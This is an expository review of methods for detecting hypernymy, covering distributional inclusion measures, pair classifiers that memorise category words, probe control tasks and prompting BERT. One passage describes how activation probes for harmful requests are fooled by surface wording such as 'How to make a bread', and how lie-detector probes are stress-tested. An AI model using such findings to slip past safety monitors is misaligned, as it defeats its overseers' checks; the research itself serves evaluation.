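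Weeds, Weir and McCarthy (2004), in *Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity*, found that context inclusion was only slightly better than word frequency at identifying the broader word in a pair. They took 2,000 nouns from the British National Corpus and represented each by the verbs that take it as an object. WordNet gave them 20,415 is-a pairs among these nouns. For each pair, they predicted that the hyponym was the word whose contexts were more fully covered by the other word's contexts. This was right for 71% of pairs, while assuming that the more frequent word was the broader one was right for 70%.

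Weeds, Weir and McCarthy also looked for the nouns that best cover a given noun's contexts. These were nearly always frequent nouns, whether the given noun was frequent (0.99) or rare (0.98), on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means only frequent nouns. They took the agreement between the two predictions as evidence that inclusion, frequency and generality of meaning go together. Because the predictions agree, a score of 71% is not evidence that a measure has detected anything beyond frequency.

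Later studies with other data had similar results. Herbelot and Ganesalingam used the British National Corpus to compare their measure with frequency on 1,279 of the true pairs in LEDS. The broader word was correctly identified in 80.8% of pairs using frequency and 79.4% using their measure, but the difference was not significant. In *More than just Frequency?* (2021), Bott and colleagues compared several measures on English and German datasets. Predictions from WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row were largely the same and correlated strongly with predictions based on frequency alone.

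A measure of meaning would have to succeed on pairs in which the narrower word is more common. People write "dog" more often than "mammal", so a method that correctly identifies "mammal" as the broader word cannot have relied on frequency. There is also no general reason for broad words to be more frequent. Herbelot and Ganesalingam point out that "time" occurs more often than "thing" in the British National Corpus, and "man" more often than "part".

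### Different measures for different rivals

Shwartz and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these measures. They computed word vectors from a Wikipedia dump and a two-billion-word collection of British web pages, and varied the measure, the type of context and the weighting. No combination was best on all four benchmarks. When the false pairs included every relation other than hypernymy, invCL came first on two benchmarks, ClarkeDE on one, and the similarity measure APSyn on one.

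Even these winners, which Shwartz and colleagues selected by their AP on the first 100 pairs, did poorly over the full ranking. On BLESS, the winner's AP was 0.05, no better than chance. On a benchmark by Lenci and Benotto, the winner's AP was 0.38, against a chance level of 0.39. The winner on EVALution did somewhat better, with 0.35 against 0.27 for chance.

A clearer pattern emerged when they tested hypernyms against one other relation at a time:

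| Relation to reject | Measures that did well | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Inclusion measures with grammatical contexts | "Wheel" and "car" share a topic, but they have different functions |
| Attributes | Cosine and other similarity measures | Attributes are adjectives, so they have different grammatical relations |
| Antonyms | SLQS, though its best settings varied by benchmark | Neither word is more general |
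| Synonyms | SLQS Row, invCL | Neither word is more general, and each includes the other's contexts |
| Co-hyponyms | None on both benchmarks that include them | The benchmarks differ in how general their hypernyms are |

Antonyms were the hardest to reject. The plain inclusion measures fail on synonyms for the same reason they fail on co-hyponyms. "Elevator" includes most of the contexts of "lift", so these measures give the pair a high score, while invCL lowers the score because "lift" also includes most of the contexts of "elevator".

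SLQS separated hypernyms from parts almost perfectly at the top of the BLESS ranking, with an AP of 1.0 on the first 100 pairs, but this result was an accident of the benchmark. A whole is often more general than its part, as in (eye, animal), and SLQS should then mistake the whole for a hypernym. However, the wholes in BLESS are all specific nouns such as "goldfish". On EVALution, which has no such restriction, SLQS came only 13th at the same task.

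Raw counts also did well in the comparison, although PPMI usually works better for judging similarity. This is possibly because raw counts preserve the difference in frequency between the two words, which is a useful clue on these benchmarks, but Shwartz and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that one unsupervised measure, unlike a trained classifier, kept its score when they added mismatched pairs such as (rifle, animal).

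### Why inclusion fails in ordinary text

If a dog barks, then a mammal barks, but people rarely write "the mammal barks", because someone who hears barking usually knows that it comes from a dog and says so. Pannitto, Salicchi and Lenci (2018), in *Refining the Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis for Unsupervised Hypernym Identification*, counted examples of this in the same collection of British web pages. "Bark" occurs 869 times with "dog" and only 16 times with "animal", although "animal" is the more frequent word. "Gallop" occurs 216 times with "horse" and seven times with "animal". The counts for "bark" still fit Hypothesis 1 read literally, since "bark" does occur with "animal", but ClarkeDE with raw counts would treat only 16 of the 869 occurrences with "dog" as shared with "animal".

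Rimell lists further reasons why a hyponym has contexts of its own. Some contexts belong to fixed expressions, such as "lion king". Others, such as "mane", apply to so few animals that they would rarely appear with the word "animal". "Lion cub" is far more common than "animal cub", because "animal" is too general to be useful there. Words at the top of the hierarchy, such as "entity", may hardly occur in everyday contexts, such as descriptions of a visit to the zoo.

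Pannitto and colleagues tried to improve the measure by looking for similar contexts when an exact match is missing. If "horse" occurs with "gallop" but "animal" does not, "gallop" still counts as shared if "animal" occurs with a similar verb, such as "move" or "run", and that verb also occurs with a close neighbour of "horse", such as "lion". On BLESS, this raised the AP for hypernyms only a little, but it lowered the AP for co-hyponyms and so separated the two better.

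Shwartz and colleagues considered the opposite hypothesis, that the hypernym's contexts are included in the hyponym's. Broad contexts such as "eat" and "live" fit both "animal" and "dog", while narrow ones such as "bark" fit only "dog". Measures based on this hypothesis perfectly separated hypernyms from unrelated words but were inconsistent on the other relations.

Both hypotheses can be correct, depending on whether a text describes some members of a category or all of them. Lo and colleagues demonstrated this with two kinds of artificial text. In the first, every sentence was about some member, such as "a dog barks". Since a dog is a mammal, "a mammal barks" is also true, and so is "a mammal flies" because of bats. The broad noun therefore appears in all the contexts of the narrow nouns below it. In the second, every sentence was about all members. "Every dog barks" is true but "every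 mammal barks" is false, whereas anything true of every mammal, such as being furry, is also true of every dog. The inclusion is therefore reversed, and the narrow noun appears in all the contexts of the broad nouns above it.

Lo and colleagues evaluated the measures by AUC, the probability that a true pair scores higher than a false one (0.5 is chance). On texts about some members, WeedsPrec and invCL were nearly perfect. On texts about all members of a tree-shaped hierarchy, WeedsPrec fell to 0.68 and invCL to 0.36, which means invCL usually scored false pairs higher than true ones. When they combined the two kinds of text, WeedsPrec rose to 0.996 and invCL to 0.89.

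However, Lo and colleagues deliberately made the texts about some members favourable by leaving out sentences such as "a dog grows", which use a general context with a specific noun. Without this restriction, a noun with only one direct hyponym would have had the same contexts as that hyponym. Writers of ordinary text mix both kinds of statement and also follow the habits that rule out "the mammal barks". On WBLESS, with vectors from Wikipedia, WeedsPrec and invCL both had an AUC of 0.71. They were much better at rejecting unrelated words (0.84 and 0.87, respectively) than co-hyponyms (0.62 and 0.57).

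### What to expect in activations

Applied to a language model, the inclusion hypothesis predicts that a feature for a broad concept will be active wherever the features for the narrower concepts it includes are active, a condition known as activation coverage. A researcher compares the tokens on which two features are active instead of the contexts in which two words occur.

One of the main obstacles to inclusion in text is that writers usually choose one word for a thing. The sentence "the dog barks" adds nothing to the distributional vector for "animal", even though a dog is an animal. A model's activation for the token "dog" can represent both concepts at once, so inclusion should hold better for features than for words. But this is not guaranteed, because the model learns to predict text. If its "dog" feature is enough to predict "barks", an active "animal" feature may add nothing to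 the prediction.

The direction of inclusion depends on what the researcher compares. The tokens on which a "dog" feature is active should be among those on which an "animal" feature is active. But if the researcher lists the features that are active for each word, the features for "animal" should be among those for "dog", since a dog has all the general properties of an animal plus more specific ones. Lo and colleagues produced the same reversal with "every". A researcher who applies WeedsPrec to lists of features as if they were lists of contexts would get the direction wrong.

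Lo and colleagues also used a test of inclusion that could apply to linear probes. In their model, the meaning of each word is a linear classifier, with a vector w and a constant b, which estimates whether the word is true of an entity z. The broad word's classifier should always give a higher score than the narrow word's. For every z of length at most 1, this holds exactly when

b(broad) − b(narrow) > length of [w(broad) − w(narrow)]

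On artificial texts about some members, this test had an AUC of at least 0.94. On WBLESS, its AUC was 0.51, and changing the training to treat statements as true of all members raised it to as much as 0.66. The test is also flawed because a classifier with a large enough constant accepts everything and so counts as broader than any other.

The loophole is another form of the frequency problem, which also affects coverage. Suppose that a "bird" feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens. An "animal" feature is active on 10,000 tokens, including 950 of those 1,000, so its coverage is 95%. A third feature has nothing to do with animals but is active on 960,000 tokens, so by chance alone it will cover about 96% of the "bird" tokens. Coverage therefore ranks the unrelated feature above "animal", the true parent. With every active token counted as 1, invCL also ranks the unrelated feature higher,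 at 0.98 compared with 0.93 for "animal". The second requirement of invCL doesn't prevent this, because a feature that is nearly always active is active on many tokens where "bird" is not.

Comparing coverage with how often each feature is active overall shows the difference. The "animal" feature is active on 1% of all tokens but on 95% of the "bird" tokens, while the unrelated feature is active on 96% of both. Frequency still matters for features, because although "mammal" can be a rarer word than "dog", a feature active on every mammal must be active at least as often as one active only on dogs. A parent feature should therefore be more frequent than its child, but it should also cover the child's tokens much better than unrelated features that are just as frequent.

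## Training a classifier and checking what it learned

Formulas such as WeedsPrec and invCL each rest on a guess about how the contexts of broad and narrow words differ. From about 2012, researchers also trained classifiers to learn the difference from labeled word pairs. The classifiers scored far higher than the formulas, but later tests showed that most had learned which words tend to be hypernyms, rather than whether one word in a pair is a hypernym of the other.

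### Early classifiers and their scores

To train such a classifier, a researcher first combines each pair's two vectors into one. If x is the vector of the supposed hyponym and y is the vector of the supposed hypernym, the two usual choices are the concatenation, which puts y's numbers after x's, and the difference y − x. Like a linear probe, a linear classifier then labels the pair as hypernymy if a weighted sum of the combined vector's numbers plus a constant is above zero.

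In *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012) trained a support vector machine on concatenated pairs of 300-number vectors. This kind of classifier finds the boundary with the widest margin between true and false pairs. They tested it on LEDS, a dataset they built for the study, by repeatedly training on nine tenths of the pairs and testing on the rest. The classifier labelled 88.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 70% for balAPinc and 58% for cosine.

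Shwartz and colleagues later got almost perfect scores with logistic regression, another linear classifier. For each kind of false pair in BLESS, their best classifier had an AP of at least 0.995 on the first 100 pairs in its ranking. The best formulas scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the same pairs.

### What the second word gives away

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, tested how much of this success came from lexical memorisation. They trained a classifier that received only the identity of the second word in each pair, without its contexts or the first word. It could learn only how often each second word appeared in true pairs, for example that most training pairs ending in "animal" were true.

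They scored it by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true pairs that a classifier accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On BLESS, this classifier had an F1 of 0.960 with or without the contexts of the words. On LEDS, where false pairs reuse the words of the true ones, memorising second words was less useful, and adding contexts raised F1 from 0.638 to 0.802.

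Levy and colleagues then split the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both training and test pairs, which required discarding about half of each dataset. Besides BLESS and LEDS, they used three datasets that cover broader kinds of entailment. The last column below shows the F1 of a rule that accepts every pair, calculated from the share of true pairs in each full dataset.

| Dataset | Best classifier | Second word's vector only | Cosine | Accept every pair |
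|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.17 |
| LEDS | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.67 |
| Nouns with similar contexts | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.46 |
| Pairs from 79 relations | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.70 |
| Medical nouns | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.14 |

On four of the five datasets, the best classifier beat the second word's vector alone by less than 0.05. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers ignored most of the information about the first word. BLESS and the medical nouns support this most clearly, because there the second word's vector does far better than accepting every pair. On the other three datasets it does no better than accepting every pair, so its closeness to the best classifier is weaker evidence. Cosine's win on nouns with similar contexts is also doubtful, because a cut-off low enough to accept every pair would give the same score.

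### Swapping the second words

If a classifier only checks whether the second word looks like a category, it should accept (banana, animal) as readily as (sparrow, animal). To test this, Levy and colleagues took the true test pairs and recombined their first and second words into pairs that were not in the list. The share of these mismatched pairs that a classifier accepts is its match error. Across all their classifiers and datasets, they found

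match error ≈ 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would thus accept about 75% of the recombined ones. The method counts every recombined pair as false, although a few may be true by accident, so it probably overstates the error slightly.

Shwartz and colleagues ran a similar test on their best classifier for telling hypernyms from random nouns in BLESS. They added 139 mismatched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), about one for every true pair. The classifier wrongly labeled 121 of them as hypernym pairs, and its AP on the first 100 pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575. A classifier that couldn't distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones would have an AP of about 0.5. The second words in the 121 pairs were general ones that occur in many true pairs, such as "animal", "object" and "vehicle".

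### Why a linear classifier cannot reject them

Levy and colleagues traced the problem to the way a support vector machine scores a new pair. It compares the pair with pairs from training, (xₛ, yₛ), multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds up the products. The comparison function is the kernel, K. In a linear support vector machine, K is an inner product. For concatenated vectors of length 1, this gives

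K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ

and for differences it gives

K = (y − x)·(yₛ − xₛ) = x·xₛ + y·yₛ − x·yₛ − y·xₛ

Every term compares a word from the new pair with a word from a training pair. The term x·y, which would measure how similar the two words of the new pair are to each other, is missing from both formulas. Adding up the comparisons therefore always produces a score with two separate parts:

score(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

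The first part depends only on the first word, and the second part depends only on the second word. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, derive the same form for any linear classifier by splitting its weights into one half for each word.

This form makes some errors unavoidable. Take two true pairs, (sparrow, animal) and (banana, fruit), and swap their second words:

score(sparrow, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(sparrow, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

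The two sides are equal because both contain the same four parts. If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is above zero, so the right side is too, and at least one of the false pairs must also get a positive score. More training data or better word vectors cannot prevent this. A linear classifier that accepts every true pair must accept at least half of the false pairs made by such swaps. Levy and colleagues measured a match error well above this minimum.

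Nonlinear kernels are a less clear case. A quadratic kernel squares the comparison, which multiplies x's numbers by y's numbers, so the score no longer splits into one part for x and one for y. Baroni and colleagues used a cubic kernel and conjectured that such products were essential to its success. Levy and colleagues object that x·y is still absent from these kernels. A quadratic classifier could in principle learn to approximate x·y from examples, but with vectors of 500 numbers it would have to find suitable weights for 250,000 products. When Levy and colleagues tested quadratic kernels, match error still stayed close to recall.

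### Generalising to new words

Shwartz and colleagues found that their classifiers lost little accuracy when they separated the training and test vocabularies. They suggested that the large drop Levy and colleagues reported came from small training sets. Shwartz and colleagues discarded about 30% of the pairs and trained on roughly 90% of the rest, while Levy and colleagues had discarded half and divided the remainder about equally.

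Separating the training and test vocabularies rules out memorisation of a word list, but it does not show that a classifier has learned the relation between two words. Shwartz and colleagues proposed that the classifier learns which regions of the vector space contain category-like words. A classifier that has learned that "device" is often a hypernym will also accept "appliance", whose vector is nearby. It has generalised, but only about a property of single words, so it still accepts (salmon, appliance).

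To find out what marks out these regions, Roller and Erk took the half of a trained classifier's weights that applies to the hypernym and searched for the words and contexts with the most similar vectors. Few of the nearest words had occurred in the training data. The nearest contexts mostly came from phrases like "animals such as cats", in which writers name a category and then its members. The classifier had picked up these contexts from labelled pairs alone, but it had learned only that "animal" often comes before "such as", which is true whatever the other word in the pair is.

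If two words are known to be a hypernym pair, a classifier can pick out the hypernym using only how general each word is. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a classifier to do this on WordNet pairs. With ordinary word2vec vectors, it had an AUC of 0.92. To keep the classifier from memorising typical hypernyms, they also included every pair in reverse order. This balances the labels, but a classifier can still learn that "animal" is usually the broader word, whichever side it is on. They kept test pairs out of the training data, but not the individual words. The result is good evidence that word vectors contain information about generality, but the classifier never had to decide whether two words were related.

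### Adding the missing comparison

The obvious fix is to give the classifier the dot product x·y. Levy and colleagues built a kernel that includes it. Together with another nonlinear kernel, it lowered match error from 0.935 times recall to 0.618 times recall. F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.859 on LEDS, where many of the false pairs are unrelated words, but only from 0.665 to 0.687 on BLESS.

Roller and Erk combined several kinds of evidence. They trained a linear classifier on concatenated vectors, removed the direction it had found from every word vector, and trained another on what remained, up to six times. At each step they recorded four numbers for a pair, where p is the direction found at that step:

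- the similarity of the two words, x·y
- how hypernym-like the second word is, y·p
- how hypernym-like the first word is, x·p
- the difference between the two, (y − x)·p

A final nonlinear classifier used all these numbers. With no words shared between training and testing, its F1 was 0.901 on LEDS and 0.631 on BLESS, compared with 0.794 and 0.612 for a linear classifier on concatenated vectors. Removing the similarity lowered F1 by 0.099 on LEDS and 0.061 on BLESS. Removing the two hypernym-likeness numbers lowered it by 0.136 on BLESS but raised it slightly on LEDS, where the same words appear in true and false pairs.

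But a word can be similar to another word and more general without being its hypernym. "Fish" is a category word, and its contexts resemble those of "sparrow", so a classifier that checks only these two properties may well accept (sparrow, fish). Levy and colleagues suspected that the contexts of single words might not contain the information needed to identify hypernyms. Given the phrase "animals such as cats", the vector for "animal" records that "such" came next and the vector for "cat" records that "such" came before, but neither records that the two words occurred in the same phrase.

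### Probes on pairs of activations

The same derivation applies to activations. If a researcher runs a language model on "sparrow" and "animal" in separate texts, concatenates the two activations and trains a linear probe, the probe's score is again f(x) + g(y). This makes the probe unsuitable for detecting a relation, because it cannot correctly label both the true pairs and their swapped versions, however accurate it is on its test set.

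The argument does not apply to an activation computed from a text that contains both words. By the end of "A sparrow is an animal", the model's layers may already have compared the two words and stored the result in the activation. A linear probe could then find that result without having to compare the words.

*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) describes a relation probe that avoids the flaw of linear probes. Its inputs were BERT's activations for a noun and a possible hypernym, each in its own Wikipedia sentence, along with the difference between the activations and the products of their matching entries, which add up to x·y. A hidden layer combined these inputs. The false pairs were also harder than usual, because each used a hypernym from the same broad group as the true one, such as (skyscraper, vehicle). A probe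 given only the hypernym scored close to chance, so the second word alone was not enough to tell true pairs from false ones.

| Input to the probe | New hyponyms, familiar hypernyms | New hyponyms and new hypernyms |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym's BERT activation only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Both words, best vectors without context | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Both words, BERT activations | 92.8% | 58.5% |

Chance is 50%, so the probe had learned almost nothing that applied to an unfamiliar hypernym. The data contained only nine hypernyms, including "bird", "tool" and "vehicle". A probe could get 92.8% by learning a separate membership test for each one and using the second word to choose which test to apply. It would then recognise a new bird as a bird without learning anything about hypernymy in general. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that BERT's activations contained no systematic hypernymy function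 that this kind of probe could find. That conclusion is careful, because nine hypernyms are very few examples for learning a general relation, and a probe trained on hundreds might have done better.

They also tested BERT directly. Given sentences such as "A robin is a ___", it chose the correct one of the nine categories for 67.5% of 576 nouns, but it was correct in both the singular and the plural for only 36.6%. Its errors included answering that cars are trees. Current models are far more capable than BERT, so these figures are out of date as a measure of what language models know, but a relation probe still needs to be tested on hypernyms missing from its training data.

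### Control tasks

Researchers who study activations developed their own check for memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model that came before BERT, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. A probe could do well by recognising the word "walk" in the activation and remembering that it is usually a verb. To measure how well probes can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. Because these labels are arbitrary, a probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

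| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels. Hewitt and Liang also found that accuracy can be misleading when choosing a layer. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0), possibly because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

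*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends control tasks and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. That goes too far, because a control task tests only for the shortcut that its labels contain. An "animal" probe that has learned to detect the countryside instead will do badly on random word labels and so look highly selective. The check is also uninformative when all the test words are absent from the training data, because no probe can then do better than chance on the control task. A probe that has learned a region of category-like words will still pass.

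*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the more basic assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method, which gets the label by prompting the model, reached 74% on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same study ranked it best. Activations contain the identity of the word, so a model may also contribute to success on the control task.

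A more useful control tests for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. This preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other connection between activation and label. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

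The same design would work for hypernymy. A researcher could shuffle the labels among all pairs that share a second word. "Animal" would keep its share of true pairs, but the first word would no longer determine which pairs are labeled true. A classifier that relies only on the second word would do equally well with real and shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

### Probes for a single concept

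A membership probe avoids the flaw of the linear pair classifier because the concept is fixed in advance and the probe's score, w·h + b, compares the concept direction w with the activation h. But w may still represent the topic or wording of the training examples instead of the concept.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this problem in probes for harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the activation at the last token of a prompt, with harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% on two other datasets, which contained only harmful requests.

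A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets. It classified at least 84% of prompts correctly, and usually more than 95%. Like the classifier that saw only the second word in BLESS, it scored high using very limited information.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. After a language model rephrased the harmless prompts in a different style, the probes correctly classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Particular words also caused errors. The probes classed 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", as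 harmful.

When asked directly, the same models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly, so they could recognise harm even though the probes had not found a direction for it. Wang and colleagues consider superficial learning inherent to probing, because it appeared at every layer and with every type of classifier they tried. But they trained every classifier on harmful and harmless prompts from separate datasets, which differ in style as well as harm, so the training data could explain the failure just as well. The accuracy figures may also exaggerate the failure, since a probe can rank new prompts in the right order and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. A misplaced cut-off would not explain why changing only the style of a harmless prompt changed the result.

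Better training data can remove some of these clues, but it is hard to know whether any remain. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes datasets designed to keep the wording from revealing the label. It also states that a single language model wrote all the examples from the same prompt, so its test accuracy may not carry over to other text.

A stricter test uses data in which the suspected clue points to the wrong answer. In ordinary data, a model usually assigns higher probability to true statements, so a probe for truth may have learned likelihood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates the two by showing the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, along with examples of such answers, so that a false answer becomes the more likely continuation. A probe that learned likelihood instead of truth will then give the wrong result. An equivalent test for the "animal"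 probe would use texts about animals in offices and texts about a countryside without animals.

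## Text patterns and prompts that contain both terms

Classifiers trained on pairs of word vectors often accepted (banana, animal) as a hypernym pair because neither vector records which other words its word belongs with. An older method looks for that information in sentences that contain both words.

### Hearst patterns

In 1992 the computational linguist Marti Hearst pointed out that writers often express is-a relations in a few fixed phrases. A program that finds "animals such as cats", "cats and other animals" or "animals, including cats" can record the pair (cat, animal). These phrases, now known as Hearst patterns, also show which term is the category, because each pattern has a fixed place for it.

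The drawback of text patterns is that both words must appear in the same sentence, in exactly the right arrangement. A collection of text may contain thousands of sentences about wrens but never the phrase "birds such as wrens". Distributional vectors avoid this problem because they give a score for any two words that each occur often enough.

Roller and colleagues returned to the patterns with much more text, searching Wikipedia and a large news collection for ten kinds of phrase. They kept a pair only if at least two of these kinds had produced it. If a pair appeared in both directions, they kept the more frequent direction. This left about 4.5 million matches and 431,000 different pairs.

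The simplest score for a pair is its share of all matches, but this favours common categories. (France, country) scores higher than (France, republic) partly because "country" is more common. Roller and colleagues therefore also calculated PPMI, this time from how often two words fill the two places in a pattern together. Both scores are zero for any pair that never appeared in a pattern.

### Filling in the missing pairs

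To score those pairs too, Roller and colleagues put the PPMI values in a table, with a row for each word as a hyponym and a column for each word as a hypernym. A singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simpler tables, each with a weight σ (its singular value) that measures how much it contributes. Keeping only the r largest weights gives a smoothed score for every pair:

score(x, y) = σ₁u₁(x)v₁(y) + σ₂u₂(x)v₂(y) + … + σᵣuᵣ(x)vᵣ(y)

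The numbers u represent x as a hyponym, and v represent y as a hypernym. These numbers are too few to reproduce every entry exactly, so words with similar rows get similar scores.

Suppose that every pair found in the text has a PPMI of 1, and that "wren" occurred in a pattern with "bird" but never with "animal". The table then has three singular values, 2.14, 1 and 0.66. Dropping the smallest changes the scores as follows:

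| | bird | animal | fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 1 → 1.11 | 1 → 0.86 | 0 → 0 |
| robin | 1 → 1.11 | 1 → 0.86 | 0 → 0 |
| wren | 1 → 0.62 | 0 → 0.49 | 0 → 0 |
| banana | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The missing pair (wren, animal) now scores 0.49, while (wren, fruit) stays at zero. But smoothing cannot distinguish a missing pair from a false one. If the third row belonged to "bat", with a match for "animal" but none for "bird", the same arithmetic would give (bat, bird) a score of 0.49.

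On most benchmarks the patterns did much better than the distributional measures. The table gives the best score of any distributional measure on each task:

| Task | Best distributional measure | Share of matches | Smoothed PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on BLESS (AP) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Detection on WBLESS (AP) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Detection on EVALution (AP) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
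| Detection on LEDS (AP) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Direction on BLESS (accuracy) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Human ratings in HyperLex (rank correlation) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Smoothing helped most in predicting direction. A pair counted as correct only if it scored higher than its reverse, so without smoothing, a pair with no matches scored zero both ways and counted as an error. The distributional measures did better than the patterns only on LEDS, which has the easiest false pairs. The two methods used different text, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because Roller and colleagues also tried distributional vectors built from the patterns' text, and these generally did worse.

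A better explanation is that patterns record which words appeared together in a phrase, which single-word vectors do not. The smoothed score also multiplies numbers for x by numbers for y, whereas a linear classifier adds a separate score for each word. The smoothed score can therefore accept (sparrow, animal) and (banana, fruit) while rejecting (sparrow, fruit) and (banana, animal).

### Asking BERT for a category

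A language model reads both words in the same context, so it does not depend on separate word vectors. It also does not need to have seen a particular pair in a pattern if it can generalise from similar pairs. The first tests of this gave BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words, sentences with the category missing. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the result depends on the question asked.

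Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT is not*, used 18 nouns in sentences such as "A robin is a ___". The correct category was always among BERT's five most probable words. It came first for only 39% to 44% of the nouns, depending on the size of the model, and every error was a repetition such as "A daisy is a daisy". When Ettinger negated the sentences, as in "A robin is not a ___", BERT still gave all 18 nouns' categories a higher probability than words that would have made the sentences true. An activation at the blank may therefore represent "bird" strongly even when the sentence is negated.

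The test also made BERT look better than it was because it used only 18 nouns. When Ravichander and colleagues extended it to 576 nouns, the correct category was among BERT's top five words for only 49% of them. BERT scored 67.5% when choosing from nine categories, but picking the category whose word2vec vector was closest to the noun's scored 60.6%, so most of BERT's success could have come from similarity. With plural sentences such as "Robins are ___", word2vec scored 54.7% and BERT scored 44.1%.

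Part of the difficulty was the wording. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, compared several prompts on 863 nouns from 25 categories:

| Prompt, with "robin" as the example | Correct first answer |
|---|---|
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2% |
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3% |
| My favorite ___ is a robin | 35.7% |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3% |
| A robin is a ___. So is a [noun with a similar word vector] | 41.2% |
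| A robin is a ___. So is a [noun from the same category] | 51.7% |

The best prompt with a single noun was one of Hearst's patterns. "Type of" states the relation most explicitly but did worst, which Hanna and Mareček attribute to the phrase being rarer in the training text. Given "mauve", it produced "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which can be mauve but are not categories that mauve belongs to. A second noun helps when the first is ambiguous. For example, "orange" could be a fruit or a colour, but alongside "purple" it can only be a colour. The 51.7% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because choosing a second noun from the same category requires already knowing the category.

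Likewise, if a concept does not show up in the activations from one prompt, the prompt may be the reason, so it is worth trying several, including one that uses a Hearst pattern.

### Transitivity

If a model represents a hierarchy rather than just a list of pairs, its is-a judgements should be transitive. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested this on 666 chains from WordNet, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. They took BERT's activation for each word in its own example sentence, joined the two activations for each pair, and gave the pair the label of the most similar pair in the training data.

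This method was right for 72.6% of pairs, where chance is 50%. It accepted 66.2% of the pairs that linked the bottom of a chain to the top, and 82.4% of such pairs when it had accepted both intermediate links. Lin and Ng concluded that BERT does not fully respect transitivity. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews this result and an earlier one by Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, and concludes that BERT acquires transitivity "to a certain extent".

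Even this milder conclusion may go too far. The squared distance between a new pair (x, y) and a training pair (xₛ, yₛ) is

|x − xₛ|² + |y − yₛ|²

so, as with the linear classifiers, nothing compares x with y. If "humanoid" resembles the first words of true pairs and "artifact" resembles the second words, the method will tend to accept both links and also (humanoid, artifact). The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% could therefore come from properties of single words. A better test would ask a model about both words in one prompt.

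### Recent models

Current models do much better on simple questions about named categories. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) asked two small Qwen3 models thousands of questions of the form "Is it true that a sparrow is a type of bird?" They scored the answers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 78.5 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 88.5, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer.

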